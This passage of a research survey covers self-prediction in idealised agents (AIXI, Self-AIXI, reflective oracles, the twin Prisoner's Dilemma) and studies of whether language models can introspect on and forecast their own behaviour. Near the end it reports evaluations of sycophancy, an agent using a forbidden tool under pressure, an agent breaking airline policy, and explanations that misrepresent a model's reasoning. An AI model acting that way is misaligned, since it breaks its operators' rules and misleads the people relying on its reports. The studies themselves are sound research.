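An inductor also doesn't choose actions, and using one inside an agent brings back the problem of the $5 and $10 bills. Once the prover has ruled out that the agent takes the $10, the theory doesn't guarantee that the inductor assigns reasonable probabilities to what would have happened if it had. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to agents that face decisions repeatedly. Such an agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis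 infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. If it repeatedly faced the choice between the two bills, it would have to test the hypothesis that taking the $10 brings $10, and would find that the hypothesis is true.

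## Agents that learn a model of their own actions

A logical inductor learns from patterns in earlier results, but it doesn't act. An agent that does act can learn to predict its next action from its record of past actions. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch this way. The method needs neither source code nor a running copy of the agent, so it avoids the regress that Echo runs into.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard developed an early version of this kind of agent in 2014, and his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes agents that model themselves as well as their surroundings. The agent's choices depend on the model, and the model has to describe those choices, so an exact model would have to include the computation that uses it. An agent with limited resources avoids this circularity because it learns only approximate models, which it fits to choices it has already made. An approximate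 model can be much smaller than the process it describes.

According to Hibbard, a self-model can help an agent judge whether more computing power would be worth having. The agent can't judge this by calculating what a more powerful version of itself would decide. A self-model can also help the agent avoid being predictable. If the agent can forecast its next move from its record, a rival with the same record can too, so the agent can choose a different move. Hibbard also suggests estimating the probability that a system will fail and making it as small as possible, rather than requiring a proof before any rewrite, as Schmidhuber does.

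### AIXI

The best-known theory of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000), has no self-model. It is a mathematical definition that no computer can run. In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) per round.

AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, so simpler environments count for more. After each percept, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the others. It then finds the plan with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

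The programs AIXI considers take actions as input and produce only percepts. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of these programs can contain an AIXI agent. If two AIXI agents meet, neither is on the other's list of possible environments, and the usual guarantee that their forecasts will become accurate doesn't apply.

Planning also takes an enormous amount of computation. With two actions and ten possible percepts per round, ten rounds can unfold in about ten trillion ways, and AIXI starts planning again after every percept.

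### Forecasting oneself instead of planning

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this planning with a forecast of its own actions. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted list of environments and adds a weighted list of policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action after any history.

A robot that goes left or right in each round can learn a simple model of its own actions. Before its first move, it gives a weight of 1/2 to "always left", 1/4 to "alternate, starting with left" and 1/4 to "toss a coin". It then goes left, right, left, which rules out "always left". These three moves had a probability of 1 under "alternate" and 1/8 under "toss a coin", so the new weights are 8/9 and 1/9. The robot now forecasts that it will go right next with probability 8/9 + 1/18, about 94 percent.

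Self-AIXI uses such a forecast for everything except the present choice:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a).$$

Here h is the history so far, ξ is the weighted forecast of the environment, and ζ is the weighted forecast of the agent's own actions. Q is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. The agent picks the action with the highest Q.

Estimating Q takes far less search than finding the best plan. For a fixed way of behaving, an average over 1,000 simulated futures has a standard error of at most 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale, however many possible futures there are. Each simulated round queries the self-model once and doesn't run a nested copy of Self-AIXI.

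The agent plans only one step ahead, but its self-model ζ makes up for this over time. As the agent's actions enter its record, ζ gradually learns to predict an agent that looks one step ahead. Planning one more step on top of that prediction has roughly the effect of looking two steps ahead, and so on. In small experiments with approximations that a computer can run, Catt and colleagues found that Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

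### What Catt and colleagues proved

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best achievable according to its beliefs about the environment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $V^{*}$ is the best expected reward from round t onwards and $V^{\pi_S}$ is Self-AIXI's. The proof rests on three assumptions:

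- The true environment is on the agent's list of environments.
- The agent's own policy is on its list of policies.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy".

The third assumption limits how much the agent can lose by departing from its usual behaviour. After the agent's own actions, the self-model's policy falls short of the best policy by some average amount. After the worst possible next action, the average shortfall must be less than 1/γ times that amount, which is only about 1 percent more if γ is 0.99.

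Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues show that the condition fails for the broad, simplicity-weighted lists that make such an agent universal. They avoid the need for it by letting the agent look further ahead as time passes. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove without the condition that Self-AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the best possible reward in the long run.

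Kim and Lee also describe an agent that forecasts only the total reward that will follow each possible action over the next H rounds, without modelling its environment or its actions. This is still self-prediction, because the total depends on what the agent does in those rounds. The agent can't learn from a total until the H rounds are over, so it enters one in each training record only every N rounds, where N is at least H. It also sometimes acts at random, which matters because no agent that never randomises can guarantee that its shortfall from the best policy will end up below a quarter of the reward scale in every environment.

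An agent that matches AIXI can still fail to find the best behaviour, because AIXI itself can fail to find it. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting the strictest standards of long-run optimality are certain to die. Roughly, an agent that has to try everything will eventually try something fatal.

### A grain of truth

The second assumption, that the agent's policy is on its own list, is harder to meet than it looks. Adding a missing policy changes the self-model ζ and therefore Q, so the agent may now follow a different policy, which may also be missing. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting lists avoid this problem.

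Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised a version of the problem for games in 1993. An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if the agent gives the true process any positive weight, which is enough for its forecasts to become accurate. It is hard to find a long list of possible processes that also includes the agents who reason with that list.

Meulemans and colleagues put the agent and its surroundings into a single object, a universe λ, which gives probabilities for both percepts and the agent's own actions. An embedded Bayesian agent keeps one weighted list of universes, and its forecasts are

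$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h), \qquad \rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h, a)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a).$$

The left-hand formula is the self-model, and the right-hand formula predicts the next percept e. The weights w on the right depend on the action a. In Self-AIXI, an action changes only the agent's beliefs about its policy. Here it can also change the agent's beliefs about the rest of the world.

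If the beliefs contain a grain of truth, the forecasts of both percepts and actions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The expected loss over all rounds is also at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the true universe's starting weight. For a universe that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and so has weight $2^{-1000}$, the limit is 1,000 bits, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per round over a million rounds.

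The limit doesn't determine when the errors occur. If the agent's policy is to go left for a million rounds and then right, it can't predict the change from its record, but it could by reading two lines of source code.

Accurate self-prediction also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every action some positive probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". This removes the division by zero that arises for an agent certain to take the $5 bill. But the agent can still falsely believe that any departure from its routine would be a disaster, and never correct that belief because it never tests it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any fixed, non-random behaviour can be the best choice under some beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts.

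### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The difference between these beliefs and ordinary ones is clearest when an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

If an agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, it defects, as in the ordinary game, and both copies get 1 point. An embedded agent that knows it is playing its twin expects the twin to make the same choice, so it compares only two outcomes, getting 2 points if both cooperate or 1 if both defect.

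Meulemans and colleagues also consider twins who don't know that they are twins. The twins play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with two hypotheses, that the other player follows the same policy as it does, or that the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same weighted list. Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, neither twin can read the other's source code.

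Suppose the "same policy" hypothesis starts at 10 percent. Let m be the share of the list, by weight, that would have defected in every round so far, and suppose that this share halves each time. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a twin is

$$q = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,m}.$$

Cooperating is better by 1 point if the other is a twin and worse by 1 point if it isn't. The agent therefore cooperates once q is above one half.

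| Round | Share m of policies that fit the record | Probability q of a twin | Choice of both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 25% | 31% | defect |
| 4 | 12.5% | 47% | defect |
| 5 | 6.25% | 64% | cooperate |

They cooperate in every later round too, because each further match makes it more likely that they face a twin. The policy "defect four times, then always cooperate" is on the list, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth and the self-model becomes accurate. But it learns late. If the share m halves again in round 5, the self-model gives cooperation a probability of only 50 percent just before that round, although the agent's calculation already makes cooperation certain.

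If the other player isn't a twin and defects in round 5, the agent gets 0 instead of 1. Twins always make the same choice in this game, so one mismatch shows that the other player isn't one, and the agent defects from then on.

The starting weights determine the result. If "always defect" starts with a fifth of the weight on the list, m never falls below 20 percent, q never rises above 36 percent, and the twins defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for giving the twin hypothesis a high starting weight, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

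Not everyone accepts that cooperating is rational. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it counts only the effects of an action. The agent's choice doesn't cause the twin's, and defecting brings one more point whatever the twin does. Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. An agent with ordinary beliefs can also end up cooperating if it starts with the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves, but then it cooperates because of a false belief about cause and effect.

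### An oracle that may toss a coin

In this example, anyone can check by hand that the agent's policy is on the list. A general solution needs a list that contains every agent that reasons about the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds one with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015.

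In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether any ordinary program stops. But it can't do this for programs that consult the halting oracle, because such a program could do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

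It answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 with probability greater than p?" The answer is always yes if the probability is greater than p and always no if the probability is less than p. If the two are equal, the answer may be random.

A contrary machine queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

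As in the halting proof, either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle may answer at random. A logical inductor handles its paradoxical sentence similarly, by settling near the price at which neither buyers nor sellers can profit.

If the machine instead follows the answer and outputs 1 after a yes, the oracle can consistently answer yes always, never, or half the time. The oracle must select one of these, and that choice determines what the machine does. Echo had no component to make this choice.

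With such an oracle, an agent can measure its own probability of taking an action by asking whether it is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty questions narrow it down to about one part in a million. The method uses only the agent's description and never runs the agent. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies a machine can carry out with the oracle include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about this same class. They also use the oracle to build a self-predicting agent of the kind Catt and colleagues wanted. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to whole universes and add an alternative, a forecaster that the programs on its own list can use.

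### The price of the oracle

No program can compute the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a contrary machine could run it, compute that the oracle would answer yes half the time, and output 0 with certainty. The correct answer would then be a definite no, which contradicts the computed probability.

Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a program can keep revising its guess for each question and will eventually settle on the right value, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can guess "never stops", run the machine, and change its guess if the machine stops, so a guess of "never stops" might still change later. Exact AIXI isn't limit-computable, but a version that comes close to the best reward is.

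Wyeth and colleagues therefore describe their solution as one that a computer can approximate arbitrarily closely. That is true in the limit, but it gives no estimate of how much computation a useful approximation needs, and an agent with a deadline has to act on its current guess.

An agent with a grain of truth can forecast its own actions, and those of others who forecast it, without the endless nesting that simulation leads to. But its forecasts are probabilities learned from a record of past actions, and it gets them only after an unknown number of rounds. If its list of hypotheses is computable, the agent itself may not be on the list, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

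Meulemans and colleagues regard their agents as an idealised model of current AI systems built on large networks that predict actions and observations in one sequence. Catt and colleagues suggest that language models could make Self-AIXI's predictions, but add that the guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the exact weighted mixture.

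## Language models that predict their own answers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that play roughly the role of source code in an ordinary program. Given some text, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers of arithmetic. At temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable token, the same question gets the same answer. At higher temperatures the choice is partly random, so the weights determine only how likely each answer is.

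The computer uses a language model's weights in every pass, but they aren't part of the text the model receives, and a model with 70 billion weights couldn't take them in as text anyway. If someone asks the model how it would answer another question, its reply has to come from something other than reading the weights. It may repeat what the training text contained about AI systems. It may follow a pattern learned from examples of the model's own answers, as a self-predicting agent's forecasts do. Or the pass that produces the reply may also compute something about how the model would answer. This last case would be privileged access, meaning that a system can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same records cannot.

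### Two models trained on one record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the test that most later work starts from. They gave a model a text to complete, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of its response would be. They also asked whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked to predict its whole response could simply answer the original prompt. The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the original prompt separately, at temperature 0, and compared its response with the prediction.

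Models that had not been trained on their own behaviour predicted their own answers about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

The first model's better accuracy could still come entirely from the examples of its own behaviour it was trained on, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples.

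| Model whose answers are forecast | Its own forecasts | Forecasts by a second model trained on its record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

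In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after the self-prediction training by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new questions about itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised its old answers should have kept predicting them.

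### Simulation inside one pass

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves internally. In their example, the network's earlier layers compute "Fuji" as the completion, and later layers extract the "u". They didn't look inside the networks to check this. If they are right, the simulation doesn't regress as Echo's does because the imagined prompt is different from the question the model is answering. The simulation also uses the network's own layers directly, without an interpreter to slow it down.

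It would also explain where the predictions fail. A movie review takes hundreds of passes, each depending on the tokens before it, and a model can't do all that computation in a single pass. The trained models couldn't beat the rule of always guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its output.

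The advantage also did not extend to every short answer. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama 70B predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o trained on Llama's recorded behavior reached 76.5 percent.

Even the successful forecasts save no computation, because forecasting the second character of an answer takes about one pass through the model, and so does starting the answer. Binder and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to know what the model does can run it.

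### Counting what an outsider would spend

That concession matters a great deal under a stricter definition of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) had proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own temperature setting from that sentence.

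Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. The sleeper wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. By that definition this is introspection, although anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues propose that a report counts as introspection only if no outsider without inside knowledge of the case could find out the same thing as reliably with the same amount of computation or less. Differences in hardware don't affect this comparison, because someone with a faster computer, like Aaronson's Alice, gets an answer sooner but doesn't use less computation.

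They then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, each model judged its own sentences and those of the other three. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models judged their own sentences no better than the others'.

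Song and colleagues cite Binder's experiments as evidence of privileged access in larger models. But their definition, applied to forecasts of behaviour, seems to exclude those results. An outsider who can query Llama can ask it the original question and read off the second character of the answer. This takes about the same computation as Llama's forecast and is almost always accurate at temperature 0, while Llama's forecast of itself is right less than half the time. Binder's comparison does show that a model has an advantage over an outsider who has only the record and can't run the model. To meet the definition's computation requirement, a forecast would have to replace a run much longer than itself.

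### Habits across many situations

Developers often want to know about a model's general behavior, such as how often it gives in to pressure, rather than a single answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' forecasts of such rates with the measured rates. It used nine published evaluations and nine models, and tested the three most capable models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

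Each evaluation covers several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Information given | Who or what the forecast comes from | Correlation |
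|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, asked about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, asked about itself | +0.24 |
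| The exact test questions | The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, asked about themselves (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking any model | +0.53 |

Models asked about themselves never scored above +0.24, and removing the reference to the model from the question did not lower the score. A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

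The analyst may have won only because Claude Sonnet 4 reads records better than the smaller models do. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read all six models' records. On average the correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's, so having produced the behaviour didn't help a model interpret it.

There was model-specific behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliably measurable variation specific to one model ranges from about 4 percent on a knowledge test to about 97 percent on tests of whether an agent follows a company's policy. The closest thing to a positive sign is that forecasts based on the exact questions added a little (+0.12) to what other models' behaviour already predicted. As they point out, that could reflect general skill at reading the questions.

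The word "you" reliably changed the level of the answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent in the same situation. A model asked "would you" tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly zero, whereas a model asked about AI agents estimates a frequency.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own measured behaviour. The models got better at predicting their answers to the kind of question used in training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. MacKay's observer has the same difficulty when the person whose behaviour is being forecast reads the forecast. A correct self-description would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after the model is trained on it, and a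 single round of training isn't designed to find one.

These results fit better with Binder's than they first seem to. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of a single answer is present in the forward pass that produces it, so training can connect a report to it. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any one pass. To report the rate, the model would need to have stored it as a fact about itself, and ordinary training doesn't reward that.

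### Would an edit change the answer?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested behaviour that is broader than one answer but narrower than a general habit. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of real prompts, 30 times each, and looks for odd behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

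Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model's description would change if the parameters had other names. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer these questions about their own transcripts. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a source not used in training. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same transcripts without this training.

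They then repeated Binder's comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each on questions about itself and on questions about the other. On questions about either model, the other model did as well as the model itself, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

There are two reasons not to read this as a refutation of Binder. First, both models are small, and the advantage Binder found had almost disappeared in GPT-3.5, the weakest model in that study. Second, Karvonen and colleagues filtered out of their main evaluation any behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording, while Binder's questions about the second character of an answer depend on such quirks. I expect an outsider to be weakest on those questions, because a general understanding of AI models doesn't explain why one model prefers Anna.

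### Explanations as forecasts

The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Five other models then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, how the original model would answer about a similar case, such as a patient who differs only in age.

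The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, it has removed a third of their errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors, depending on the model.

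Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one written by a different-family model that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model explained | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

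In every family, the models' own explanations helped the predictors more than an outsider's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. But the outsider's explanations gave about nine tenths of the same benefit, so most of it came from having a plausible account of the answer, whoever wrote it. Some of the gap may come from the private reasoning that most of these models write before answering, which the outsider didn't see. Gemma 3, which writes none, had the smallest advantage.

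Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

An explanation also takes many tokens to generate, while the answer it helps to predict is a single yes or no, so running the model on the second patient would take less computation. The explanation can be worth generating for this purpose only when somebody applies it to many similar cases or can't run the model.

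### Tests that the input can solve

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must require two things. The first is privileged access, so that a model can't pass using only cues in the input. The second is what they call second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations rather than only using them.

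One group of earlier experiments fails the first condition. The experimenters computed a label for each sentence from a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Models that succeeded appeared to have access to their own internal states. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on word representations that no layer of the network had processed, and these matched or beat the models. In one such experiment, Gemma 3 27B labelled 48 percent of cases correctly and the classifier labelled 57 percent correctly. When Singh and colleagues built labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

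A different kind of experiment meets the first condition by design. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than tampering in particular. Only Anthropic can run the original experiment on Claude, so this objection is untested there.

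Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models may have had privileged access, but add that a model simulating its own answer meets only the first condition for introspection. This affects whether to call the result introspection, but matters much less for forecasting, because a simulated answer can be right whether or not the network represents it as its own.

### Forecasting a long run in one pass

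A short forecast saves computation only if it replaces a long run. Lloyd's theorem rules out a fast method that is always right, but it allows a learned forecast that is often right.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, without special training, to predict one of the first ten words of their own answer. The models scored between 38 and 60 percent. In a harder task, each model reasoned step by step through two-option moral dilemmas, ten times each, and then had to predict its choices without reasoning. Scores on this task ranged from 54 to 70 percent. Across all the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

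In the dilemma task, Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's forecasts matched its reasoned choices more closely than its snap answers did, so the forecasts were more than snap answers. A single pass can therefore hold some information about where a long piece of reasoning will end. The task makes this easier because the reasoning, however long, ends in one of two options, and the forecast can leave out the steps in between.

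Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, measured more directly how much computation one pass can replace. They forecast how likely a reasoning model is to repeat its answer when run again. Measuring this takes several new runs of up to thousands of tokens each. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model with public weights, ten times on each prompt and trained a copy of it to forecast the result in one pass.

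With only the prompt, the copy's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the measured consistency. When the copy also had the reasoning and answer from one finished run, the correlation rose to 0.57. The run therefore produced much of the usable information, and a forecaster that hadn't spent the compute on a run didn't have it.

Once one run exists, the forecast takes little computation. On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the trained copy reached 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.22 and 0.27 by reading the same reasoning, using more than 10,000 times as much computation. However, the training data required all those repeated runs.

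Training turned the copy into a separate program, so it isn't a model reporting on itself. The original OLMo, given its own reasoning to read, forecast much worse than the copy and worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude. Starting from OLMo's weights did help the copy, since a network of the same design that started from random weights reached only 0.48. The benefit may come from a general grasp of language rather than anything specific to OLMo.

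Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations include runs in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Models given the exact test material predicted their own behavior with an average correlation of about +0.34 on the four evaluations with short exchanges and about +0.13 on the three with long agent runs, where they saw only the opening situation.

Length isn't the only cause. In one of the three, which tests whether an agent uses a forbidden tool under pressure, the models' forecasts of their own behavior reached only +0.06, while their forecasts about AI agents in general reached +0.43.

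In another, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent while a simulated customer demands something the airline's policy forbids. Measuring how often the model gives in takes eight conversations of up to 40 steps for each task. Fifteen methods of forecasting the result without running those conversations scored +0.24 or less. They ranged from asking the model to averaging what other models did.
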